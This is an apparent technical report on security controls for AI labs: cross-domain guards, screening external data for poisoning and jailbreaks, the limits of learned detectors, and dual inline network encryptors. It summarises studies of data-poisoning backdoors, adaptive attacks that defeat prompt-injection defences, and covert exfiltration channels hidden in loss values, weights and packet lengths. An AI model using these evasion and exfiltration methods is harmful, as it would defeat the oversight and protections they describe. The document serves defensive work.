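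The parser is a weak point because it has to read the attacker's file in its full complexity, and a bug could let the attacker take control of it. Glasswall, another vendor, therefore uses software to rebuild the file and an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, to verify the result. An attacker who takes over the software still has to produce a simple file that the hardware accepts.

Glasswall based this design on an import pattern from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is now retiring its original import and export patterns, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. In the replacement, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks and asks organisations to follow each data flow from end to end and choose controls to suit the threat.

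Exports are harder to check than imports. There are many ways to hide data inside other data. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a system handling complex formats can reduce the capacity of these hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them. Human reviewers need technical help to find hidden content, and they get worse at it as files become longer or more frequent.

### What "Raise the Bar" requires

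In the United States, a cross-domain office within the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for these systems. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, covers every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and every one sold for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. Green Hills Software, a vendor, dates the first version to 2018. The detailed requirements are on restricted government sites, so outsiders learn about them mainly from briefings and vendors.

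Adam says the office updates the requirements every year. US agencies can deploy only systems on the office's approved list. Certified laboratories test new systems and any later changes to them. He recommends buying or modifying an existing product, because developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* lists redundant, always invoked and non-bypassable among the properties a cross-domain system needs. This means that more than one filter checks the data, the checks run every time, and no path leads around them. Redundant filters help only if they fail independently. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.01% of attacks get past both, but if both use the same faulty library, the second may add nothing.

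NIST's control *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires redundant and independent filters for each type of data. Independent filters use different code and supporting libraries and run in separate processes. For example, two filters for JPEG images would use JPEG libraries from different vendors.

Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* reported that Raise the Bar's demands made designs more complex, affected cost and performance, and led some vendors to leave the market. A private AI lab does not have to comply with Raise the Bar, and version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard does not include AC-4(27). A lab that wanted an approved filter for an unusual AI file format would need to start soon, because two to five years of development could run past the 2028 or 2029 target for SL5.

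### Viewing another network without moving files

The systems described so far are transfer systems, which deliver data to another network. An access system only lets a user view and control a computer on another network. Keystrokes and mouse movements go one way and a picture of the screen comes back, while the files stay where they are. Adam says access systems have the most units in use.

Someone on a high-side machine can "browse down" to a low-side desktop, for example to read web pages. "Browsing up" from a less trusted machine is much riskier, because malware on that machine could record the screen and issue commands. The Australian Signals Directorate says nobody should ever browse up to classified information. A researcher who opened a session in a weight enclave from an ordinary laptop would be browsing up.

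Even browsing down carries risks, such as a user typing a secret into the wrong window. The SL5 draft's ban on external connections also appears to rule out browsing down to the internet. An access system cannot deliver a training set, so a lab would need a transfer system regardless.

### How long 100 TB takes

Few published measurements show how fast a guard works with its filters switched on. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues, 2026) provides some for a prototype. The prototype connected two virtual machines on one chip through an FPGA circuit, which checked every message against the grammar of JSON, a common text format for structured data, and dropped any that broke the rules.

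Their messages were small, at most 1,472 bytes. Checking them added no more than 407 microseconds of delay and reduced throughput by at most 28%, to about 10 Mb/s. The underlying parser had reached 24 Mb/s in earlier work. Cliche and colleagues cite an experimental filter that reached 3 Gb/s but inspected the contents only of packets that had failed a header check. They also cite the XTS Diode, which BAE Systems advertises at up to 10 Gb/s, but they attribute that figure to laboratory conditions and doubt that it includes any content filtering.

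| System | Rate | What it checks | Time for 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype by Cliche and colleagues | 10 Mb/s | JSON grammar of every message | 2.5 years |
| Earlier JSON parser | 24 Mb/s | JSON grammar | 13 months |
| Experimental packet filter | 3 Gb/s | Contents of packets that fail a header check | 3 days |
| BAE Systems diode | 10 Gb/s, advertised | Probably no contents | 22 hours |

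Each time is 8 × 10¹⁴ bits divided by the rate, not counting repair packets or pauses. Inspection is the slow step, and carrying drives by hand would not avoid it.

A lab could speed up inspection by running many filters in parallel, since a text dataset consists of separate documents. Moving 100 TB in a week requires 1.3 Gb/s, or about 130 copies of the prototype. This estimate is rough because many documents are longer than the test messages. The prototype also checks only whether the JSON is well formed, so it can't detect poisoned text inside it.

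### Staging areas and human review in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues also want a lab to check for poisoned text. Under their version of control AC-4, all external data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors there look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), attempts to poison training and other inputs designed to mislead a model. The rule covers everything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and sound. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine.

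The draft does not specify how approved data crosses from the staging area. Staff could carry it on drives, which would preserve the air gap. It is less clear whether an inbound diode would violate the ban on external network connections, and a lab that moves data every day would need to know whether it could use one.

AC-4(9) covers human review, which applies only to quarantined data, meaning items that a detector flagged, could not process or found ambiguous. The lab can review all of these items or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. The draft's overview implies a stricter rule, that all external data stays in staging until it has passed both automated detection and human review.

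The stricter interpretation is impossible to follow for a training set. At six bytes a word, 100 TB of text is nearly 17 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 550,000 years to read it. Even if the detectors flagged only one document in a thousand, reading the flagged documents would take more than 550 working years, so a lab would have to review a sample or discard most of them unread.

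Most of a training set would therefore enter without anyone reading it, and its safety would depend on the detectors, which may themselves use machine learning. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They ask labs to record which detector version screened each piece of data, so that staff can scan it again when detection improves. A second scan could reveal poisoned documents, but a model might already have trained on them.

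### A log, a package and a checkpoint

Format checks work much better for some AI files than for others. A training log is close to ideal. Each line might contain only a time, a step number and the loss (a measure of the model's error), so a strict grammar can reject everything else. The guard can also rewrite each number with fewer digits. This matters for exports because three unnecessary digits in a number can hide about 10 bits of stolen data, so 1.6 million loss values could carry the 2 MB training pipeline from the earlier example. Error messages are harder to control because they can contain almost any text.

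A Python package usually arrives as a zip archive of source code, sometimes with compiled programs. A guard can unpack it and reject files that do not belong, but checking syntax will not catch malicious Python, which follows the same grammar as any other Python. Rebuilding the package does not help much, since a version that still does everything the original did will also carry out the attack. Rebuilding also changes the package's hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Before letting a package in, a lab has to check where it came from, review the code and run it in an isolated test environment.

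The risk of transferring a checkpoint depends largely on its file format. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has traditionally saved checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when someone loads the file. Newer versions of PyTorch block most of these instructions by default. A safetensors file contains only a short JSON header followed by blocks of numbers. The header lists each block's name, shape and position. A guard can check the header completely and confirm that the blocks fill the file exactly.

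Inspecting a model's weights reveals very little, because almost any pattern of bits is a valid weight. A model with a backdoor has the same format as a clean one, and a thief can hide other data in the last few bits of each weight. Rounding the weights would destroy some of that hidden data, at the risk of making the model slightly worse, but a backdoor could survive. A lab that imports an outside model therefore has to trust the publisher or test how the model behaves.

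## What does AI add to a cross-domain solution, and can it be trusted there?

An AI-enhanced cross-domain solution uses a learned model to help decide whether an item may cross. The model's behaviour comes from training examples, whereas the filters in a conventional guard follow rules that engineers wrote.

Vendors and commentators use "AI" more loosely. Nextgov's *Bridging the gap* (2025), an opinion article, describes a hypothetical intelligence analyst whose AI tool is on a classified network but needs public data, and a cross-domain solution brings the two together. Everfox's *Unleashing AI* promotes AI queries that run at several classification levels. In both cases the AI benefits from the transfer but does not decide what crosses.

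A model that does help decide could do five jobs:

| Job | Direction | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Classify how sensitive an item is | Mostly out | Vendors' claims |
| Find malicious code | In | Common in antivirus products, which a guard can use as one of its filters |
| Find poisoned or manipulative data | In | Research prototypes and vendors' claims |
| Summarise an item for a human reviewer | Both | Possible with current language models, but apparently untested at a boundary |
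| Rewrite content so that less leaves | Out | Research prototypes, such as the compression methods of Rinberg and colleagues |

The vendors' claims are hard to judge. Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* promises protection from data poisoning but names no learned filter and gives no error rates. *Hidden Threats in AI Data*, also from Owl, says the company's products quarantine data suspected of containing hidden messages. GovConWire reports that the US Air Force has given General Dynamics Information Technology a $120 million order for an "AI-powered" system to secure information at all classification levels. The order shows demand for such a system but doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

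### Why fixed rules are not enough

Tenable's *Detection of Unsanctioned Information* reproduces older NIST guidance on what a filter between two networks should look for. The guidance gives two examples, malicious code and "dirty words" (forbidden terms). Ordinary software can search for both if someone has already listed the words and the known malware.

A poisoned document may be valid text that does harm only because a model learns from it. Format checks and file rebuilding let such a document through.

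Exports have a similar problem. A word list can catch a project's code name but not a training trick described in new words. Any usable bandwidth cap still lets a few sentences through, so a person or a model has to check the meaning of outgoing text.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of them. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, that is about one poisoned document in a million.

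The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

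The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to insert, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. At 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this figure comes from a single training run. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal any problem.

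Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because the attack's success rose with model size, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

A filter can force an attacker to plant more poisoned documents. If 250 have to get through and the filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 25,000. This is only true if the filter's misses are random. An attacker who finds a style of writing that the filter always misses needs just 250. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison.

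### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Some poisoned training data gets past filters even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote thousands of short answers that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom. Other models fine-tuned on these answers picked up the preference. A language model used as a filter, and given a full description of the attack, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Simpler versions of the filters flagged between 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so the filters could barely tell poisoned answers from clean ones. Yet the same kinds of filter caught every sample of a standard backdoor attack.

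Rewriting the text did not reliably help either. When another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 44% of tests, down from 64%. An unpoisoned model would almost never name it.

These results apply to fine-tuning, and in the main experiments every answer in the dataset was poisoned. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned data, so a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pretraining set would probably have no effect. The attack is more relevant to a lab that imports a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the pattern.

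Published detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in content that a model reads). They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on 420 fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could see the outcomes and revise the attacks. The test with revised attacks used 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so 50% may overstate the usual failure rate.

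An attacker outside an isolated network has fewer chances to adapt, because the lab does not report which documents it rejected. But an attacker at the SL5 level could steal a copy of the detector, or build a similar one, and practise on it.

Even without such practice, a small change in the attack can defeat a detector. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested six detectors on documents that a model retrieves to answer a question. When one of the five retrieved documents was poisoned, two detectors scored 0.999 at telling poisoned sets from clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When all five were poisoned, their score fell to 0.46, and none of the six detectors caught more than 4 of 96 successful attacks, even at a setting meant to allow 20% false alarms.

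High scores can also come from flaws in the test data. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) warns that in some test sets the poisoned documents repeat the target question word for word, or differ in length from clean ones. A detector may have learned only these clues, which a real attacker could avoid.

### One hostile item in a million

A detector's false alarms can matter as much as its misses. Let p be the share of hostile items, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. For each hostile item it catches, the number of harmless items it holds back is

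f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

Suppose one item in a million is hostile, and the detector catches 99% of hostile items and flags 1% of harmless ones. It then holds back about 10,000 harmless items for each hostile one it catches, so almost all of its alarms are false even though it classifies 99% of items correctly.

The next table keeps the other two numbers fixed and changes the false-alarm rate. The last column shows how long one person would need to read everything held back from 100 TB of text, reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

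| False-alarm rate | Harmless items held per hostile item caught | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,101 | 5,600 years |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 560 years |
| 0.01% | 101 | 56 years |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 7 months |

Some current detectors have higher false-alarm rates than the one in the first row. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of images and captions, removed 5% to 10% of the items from clean datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of several sources. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier false-alarm rate that was measured on the wrong kind of traffic. In ordinary use, the detector flagged more than half of harmless sessions once the AI agent had any facts stored in its memory. A lab would have to measure false alarms on its own data before it could plan how many reviewers to hire.

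Reviewers would also find the work discouraging. At 750 words a document, one person could read 40,000 flagged documents a year. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about four of the 40,000 would be hostile, and those four might look as harmless as the rest. People who almost never find anything tend to approve items out of habit.

For bulk training text, the lab can avoid this by deleting whatever the detector flags without reviewing it. Losing 1% of a web dataset does little harm, though losing 20% would do more. The lab can't simply delete an item it specifically needs, such as a security patch or a particular research paper, so reviewers' time is better spent on those.

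Reviewers also catch more attacks for the same effort when they check sources where attacks are more common. If one in a thousand items from a source is hostile, the same detector holds back only about ten harmless items for each hostile one. Thiergart and colleagues also call for more intensive review of riskier data.

### What AC-4(15) asks for

NIST control AC-4(15) requires an organisation to examine information that moves between security domains and to block whatever it has defined as unsanctioned. Thiergart and colleagues define "adversarial content" as unsanctioned, which makes the screening in their staging area mandatory. The lab sets its own thresholds, which should be stricter for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code.

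The control does not require the detector to be a learned model, but fixed rules can recognise little of this content. It does require detectors to resist attempts to bypass them. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's defences insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, so no lab can yet fully meet this requirement against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They ask labs to fund detection research, and they list as an open question whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

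Mandatory screening is still reasonable because it stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for skilled ones. However, staff might wrongly assume that data is safe because it passed screening.

Under the draft's rule on human review, reviewers see only quarantined data, so they can learn how many alarms are false but not how much poison the detector missed. To estimate the misses, a lab would have to review some of the data that passed, or plant hostile documents of its own and count how many the detector catches. Planted documents test only for attacks the lab already knows about.

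### Why an assessor cannot verify a learned filter

Under NIST's AC-4 control, organisations should consider how trustworthy their filters are. An assessor can read a small parser's code, compare it with the grammar it should enforce and sometimes prove that it accepts only input that fits that grammar. But a learned filter may have billions of weights, with no specification of what each one should be. There is also no exact definition of "poisoned" to check the filter against.

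The alternative is testing. If a detector catches all of n hostile samples, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about

3 / n

To show that an AI filter misses fewer than one in 10,000 attacks, an assessor would need to test it on about 30,000 hostile samples and see no misses. The result would hold only for attacks similar to the samples, and an attacker would deliberately try something else.

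Updates make this harder because detectors need retraining as attacks change, and each new version may make mistakes that the old one did not. SealingTech's *Cross Domain Solutions and Weapons Systems* promotes pluggable filters, which developers could adapt rapidly to new threats. A learned filter could be one of these, but under Raise the Bar a certified laboratory has to test later changes to an approved system. An AI lab bound by those rules would have to choose between an up-to-date detector and a fully tested one.

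A learned filter is also a new target, because it has to process the attacker's content. Thiergart and colleagues mention code written to mislead the language models that review it. If a model can approve items by itself, an attacker who misleads it can get those items approved.

### Letting the model block but never approve

One compromise is to let the model block or flag an item, while simple hardware decides what is allowed to pass:

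item crosses = hardware check passes AND model raises no objection

The model reads a copy of the item and sends back a single yes-or-no signal. It never supplies the item itself and has no other connection to the protected side. If an attacker deceives the model, the hardware check still applies, so the boundary is no weaker than it would be without the model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for leaving the final decision to simple mechanisms. It tested nine defenses meant to keep a model from revealing secrets, using an automated attacker that learned from failed attempts. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before it reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a check because the secrets were fixed in advance.

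Under this arrangement, an attacker could try to make the model block useful items, such as an urgent security patch, so staff need a way to overrule it. The override should require two people, or it becomes an easy way around the filter.

Summaries for human reviewers do not fit this scheme. A hostile document could contain instructions that make the model leave the harmful part out of its summary, and the reviewer would approve something they had never seen. Having the model highlight suspicious passages in the original would be safer. A model that rewrites outgoing content does not fit either, because its own words cross the boundary, though the hardware's outbound bandwidth cap can still limit how much leaves.

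The compromise helps least with poisoned training data. The hardware check accepts any valid text, so the model is the only filter that might stop a poisoned document. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where the content came from. A lab could admit only data signed by publishers it trusts, and simple code can check the signatures. But most web text is unsigned, so a strict rule would exclude much of what labs train on.

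A lab can also look for the damage after training. Draganov and colleagues questioned their fine-tuned models and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of models with a constant hidden preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

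## How do inline network encryptors work?

An inline network encryptor is a dedicated box that protects a link between two sites of the same isolated network. It encrypts everything leaving its site over that link and decrypts what arrives. Each box needs another at the far end with matching keys.

Servers could encrypt their own traffic instead, but an intruder who took over a server could then turn off its encryption. A separate box runs much less software, so it gives an attacker fewer ways in, and it encrypts the traffic of every machine behind it.

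### One packet, from site to site

Suppose a server in one data centre sends a packet to a server in another, and the encryptors use IPsec, a set of internet standards for encrypting traffic between networks. The packet reaches the first encryptor's red port with both servers' addresses in its header. The encryptor looks up the destination in a table to find which remote encryptor serves it, and discards the packet if the table has no entry. Otherwise, it encrypts the whole packet, including the header, with AES-GCM and attaches a tag.

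Routers on the black network cannot read the encrypted packet's addresses, so the encryptor places it inside a new packet that shows only the addresses of the two encryptors. This step is called encapsulation. The far encryptor checks the tag, and it checks the sequence number to detect whether someone has recorded an old packet and sent it again. If both are valid, it removes the outer header, decrypts the original packet and sends it out of its red port.

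The black port discards everything that lacks a valid tag, except the messages that two encryptors exchange to agree on keys. An encryptor has to read some of these messages before it can tell who sent them, so the code that handles them is especially exposed to attack.

### Encrypting at the IP layer or the Ethernet layer

HAIPE, short for High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor, is the US government's version of IPsec for classified networks. The government does not publish the full specification.

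MACsec works one layer lower, on Ethernet frames, the units of data that network devices pass to their neighbours. It leaves the hardware addresses at the front of each frame readable and encrypts the rest, including the IP packet and its addresses. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption*, a set of security requirements for such products, describes two ways to use it. In the classic hop-by-hop arrangement, two neighbouring devices protect the link between them. On a longer path, every switch decrypts and re-encrypts each frame, so the lab has to trust every switch. In the other arrangement, MACsec runs across a telecoms carrier's Ethernet service.

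For that second case, IEEE's *802.1AEcg-2017* defined the Ethernet Data Encryption device (EDE), a box with two ports that keeps traffic encrypted across the carrier's whole network. EDE-CIS is the US government's specification for making EDEs from different manufacturers work together. In *Ethernet Data Encryption device (EDE) interoperability*, Seaman explains that protected frames must reach the far device without any extra tag in front of them, so a carrier that adds its own tags has to remove them before delivery.

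| | IP layer (IPsec, HAIPE) | Ethernet layer (MACsec, EDE-CIS) |
|---|---|---|
| What an eavesdropper can read | The two encryptors' IP addresses | The hardware addresses on each frame |
| What an eavesdropper can still measure | Packet sizes and timing | Frame sizes and timing |
| What can lie between the boxes | Any IP network, including the internet | Direct fibre, or a carrier service that delivers frames intact |
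| Bytes added to a large packet | 56 for IPsec | 32 for MACsec |

If a router sits just behind each Ethernet encryptor, the readable hardware addresses are those of the two routers and reveal little. Without routers, an eavesdropper could count the machines at each site.

A lab that leases its own fibre can use either layer, but would probably choose Ethernet encryption because it adds fewer bytes and has faster products. If the lab's traffic has to cross other companies' routers, it needs IPsec.

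### How many bytes encryption adds

IPsec with AES-GCM adds a new IP header of 20 bytes, an IPsec header of 8, a counter value of 8 and a tag of 16, which makes 52. It also adds a two-byte trailer and pads the encrypted part to a multiple of four bytes. A packet of L bytes therefore becomes

52 + 4 × ⌈(L + 2) / 4⌉

bytes long, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 1,500-byte packet grows to 1,556 bytes. A second encryptor treats those 1,556 bytes as its own input and produces 1,612.

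MACsec adds a 16-byte header and a 16-byte tag. On a link with only two devices, the header can omit the sender's identifier, which shortens it to 8 bytes. The table uses the 16-byte header.

| Encryption | Bytes added | Share of a 1,500-byte packet | Share of a 9,000-byte packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MACsec layer | 32 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| One IPsec layer | 56 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Two MACsec layers | 64 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
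| IPsec inside MACsec | 88 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Two IPsec layers | 112 | 7.5% | 1.2% |

These figures assume IPv4. IPv6 adds another 20 bytes per IPsec layer, and the overhead HAIPE adds may differ. Ignoring Ethernet framing, a 400 Gb/s line with two IPsec layers would carry about 372 Gb/s of useful traffic in 1,500-byte packets, or 395 Gb/s in 9,000-byte packets.

Large packets work only if every device on the path accepts them. *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*, from the US defence company General Dynamics, lists support for these "jumbo frames" on one of the company's IP encryptors. If the black network accepts at most 1,500 bytes, servers behind two IPsec layers must limit their packets to 1,390 bytes. Otherwise an encryptor or router has to split each full-sized packet in two, which adds work and can sharply reduce throughput.

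Encryption increases the size of short packets by the largest proportion. A 40-byte acknowledgement becomes 96 bytes after one IPsec layer and 152 after two. Bulk transfers contain few short packets relative to their volume, but a service that sends each token in its own packet would use several times more bandwidth than it would without encryption.

### Three ways to gain confidence in a box

A sound cipher does not protect data if the encryptor generates predictable keys or leaks them. The United States has three main schemes for checking encryptors for such flaws.

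FIPS 140-3 is NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and holds the keys. Accredited laboratories test a module against one of four levels. At Level 3, the module has to verify each operator's identity individually and erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover. It also has to either withstand abnormal voltage and temperature, which attackers use to force errors, or shut down. Thiergart and colleagues make Level 3 the minimum for encryptors between sites. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires validated cryptography but not Level 3.

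A FIPS certificate covers the cryptographic module, which may be a single chip or circuit board inside the encryptor. The software that handles packets and key-agreement messages may fall outside that module, so a buyer has to check what the certificate includes.

NSA gives Type 1 certification to encryptors for classified information, but does not publish its full criteria. General Dynamics' *Compare TACLANE Encryptors* lists two families of algorithms on most of its models: Suite A, which NSA keeps secret, and CNSA, which is public. It also marks almost all the models as controlled cryptographic items, which the US government requires owners to track.

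*TACLANE-FLEX (KG-175F) Encryptor*, an entry in NATO's product catalogue, describes a device with a removable "cryptographic ignition key". Without the key, the device does not work and counts as unclassified, which makes it safer to ship and store. Staff can transport the device and its key separately.

Type 1 equipment is available only to governments and their contractors. Thiergart and colleagues call it a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and suggest that labs may prefer it if the government cooperates. They have not settled whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

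The third scheme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, lets US agencies protect classified data with two layers of commercial products instead of one Type 1 box. NSA publishes a design, or "capability package", for each common use. The package for linking sites is Multi-Site Connectivity, which NSA's *Capability Packages* lists as version 1.3.0, dated March 27, 2026.

In this design, red traffic passes through an inner encryptor, crosses a short "gray" network with one layer of encryption, and then passes through an outer encryptor onto the black network. Either layer can use IPsec or MACsec. The agency chooses products from NSA's approved list and registers the finished system. A private lab has no classified network to register, but it could buy similar products and copy the layout.

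### The Rule of Two

The SL5 Standard uses this layered approach too. Its version of control SC-8(1) requires encryptors on all traffic between facilities, to hide the data and detect changes. SC-13 specifies the FIPS level. SC-29, a control on using diverse technology, requires at least two encryptors from different manufacturers in series on each connection. The standard takes this "Rule of Two" from a handbook for NSA's commercial programme. It is stricter than NSA in one respect, because NSA can accept two products from the same manufacturer if it judges them sufficiently independent.

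An attacker who takes over the outer encryptor through a firmware bug finds only packets that the inner encryptor has already encrypted, and needs a second flaw in a different company's product to read them. The outer layer likewise protects the traffic if the inner encryptor has a fault, such as repeating a counter value under one key. Using two suppliers also makes a backdoor planted at one of them harder to exploit.

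The benefit depends on how different the boxes are. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a way through each box. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.25% chance of getting through both. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw in a component that both boxes contain, the total rises to about 1.2%, most of it from the shared component.

SC-29 defines different suppliers as different companies producing the encryptors. Two such companies could still buy the same network chip or use the same open-source cryptographic library, so a lab that wants diversity has to ask both for a list of components. Both encryptors will probably use AES-GCM, and if both use IPsec, they share any flaw in that standard. Running IPsec inside MACsec avoids relying on a single protocol, but both layers still use the same cipher.

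NIST warns in its text for SC-29 that diversity can add complexity and management work, which may lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Staff have to learn two products, install two sets of updates and keep two sets of rules consistent.

An intruder who is already on the red side does not have to defeat the encryptors, which carry the intruder's packets to the other site along with everyone else's. A break-in at a small remote office could therefore spread to a data centre, so a lab still needs access controls and monitoring inside each site.

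### What traffic patterns reveal

Neither layer hides how much data is moving or when. An observer on the cable could guess from regular bursts that a lab was copying checkpoints, or from a halt in traffic that a training run had failed.

An intruder on the red side could also use these patterns to send data out. IPsec and MACsec roughly preserve the length of each packet, so by choosing among 256 lengths, the intruder could send 8 bits per packet to an accomplice measuring packets on the outside cable. The accomplice would not need to break any encryption. At 1,000 packets a second, the 2 MB training pipeline from the earlier example would take about 33 minutes to send, though other traffic would add noise and slow the transfer. The bandwidth cap on the weight enclave would still limit theft of the weights, but it would not protect research code, which sits outside the enclave.

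The remedy is to send packets of one size at a constant rate and fill the gaps with dummy data. An observer then sees the same stream whether the lab is busy or idle. On a dedicated fibre, this wastes little except electricity. On a shared or metered line, the lab would pay for capacity it does not use. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* lists traffic flow security, the general term for such measures, among the encryptor's features but gives no figure for its effect on throughput.

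### How fast the products are

Makers often quote speed as the sum of both directions, so a "200 Gb/s aggregate" encryptor carries 100 Gb/s each way. The table lists one-way rates for products from two US suppliers and the time each product would take to move a 15 TB checkpoint at full speed.

| Encryptor | Layer | One way | Time for 15 TB | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics TACLANE-10G | IP | 10 Gb/s | 3.3 hours | 210 W |
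| Viasat KG-142 | Ethernet | 100 Gb/s | 20 minutes | Not given |
| General Dynamics TACLANE-ES400, one module | Ethernet | 400 Gb/s | 5 minutes | 360 W |
| The same, two modules | Ethernet | 800 Gb/s | 2.5 minutes | 640 W |

The two ES400 modules fit in a chassis one rack unit (about 4.4 cm) high. To match a single module, a lab would need 40 of the 10 Gb/s boxes at each end of the link. Each box is two units high, so the 40 boxes at one end would fill almost two racks and draw 8.4 kW.

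The 400 Gb/s equipment may not be fully available yet. NSA awarded the contract to develop it in 2022, according to General Dynamics' *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor* (2022). The company's comparison chart describes its whole range as certified, but its *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions (100Gb-1.6Tb)* is headed "coming soon" and gives no certification date for the ES400. The ES400 is the fastest model in the company's newer overview, *TACLANE E-Series Enterprise Security Solutions*.

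Under the Rule of Two, the slower of the two encryptors limits the speed of the link. If a lab put an ES400 in series with a KG-142, the link would run at 100 Gb/s. Using the full 400 Gb/s would take four KG-142s in parallel at each end, plus equipment to divide the traffic among them. The speed gap between devices may be wider at the IP layer. Defense Advancement's *KG-255X Inline Network Encryptor*, a trade directory entry, lists a model that can run HAIPE at "up to 2 Gbps (1 Gbps aggregate)". The two numbers are probably swapped, which would mean 1 Gb/s in each direction.

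All the products in the table are for classified government networks, so a private lab could not simply order them. It would have to find two commercial suppliers whose FIPS 140-3 Level 3 modules run at the speed it needs.

Published latency figures are vaguer. General Dynamics and Viasat both claim "near zero" latency for their high-speed Ethernet encryptors but give no number or test method. A decryptor that checks the tag before releasing any data must wait for the whole packet, which sets a lower limit on latency. For a 9,000-byte packet, the wait is 0.18 microseconds at 400 Gb/s and 7.2 microseconds at 10 Gb/s. Processing adds an unknown amount. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a 100 km link has a delay of about 500 microseconds each way. Between cities, distance probably adds more delay than encryption, but a lab should measure its own encryptors under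 load.

### Loading and changing keys

Each encryptor needs an initial secret before it can prove its identity to its partner. Staff can load a shared key into both encryptors by hand, or each encryptor can create a private key and receive a certificate, a signed statement of its identity, from an authority that both trust. General Dynamics' E-Series accepts keys over a network from the US government's key management system. It also accepts pre-placed keys, which suit networks without outside connections.

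A private lab would have to run its own certificate authority inside the isolated network. An attacker who controlled that authority and was able to intercept traffic on the cable could impersonate one of the sites. The inner and outer encryptors should therefore use separate authorities, so that compromising one authority does not defeat both layers of encryption.

The boxes use their initial secrets to agree on temporary keys for the traffic itself. According to IEEE's *802.1AE*, MACsec's key agreement protocol finds the authorised devices and elects one as the key server, which distributes the temporary keys to the others. Each frame carries a number that identifies its key. During a key change, the receiver can accept frames that use either the old or the new key, so traffic does not have to stop.

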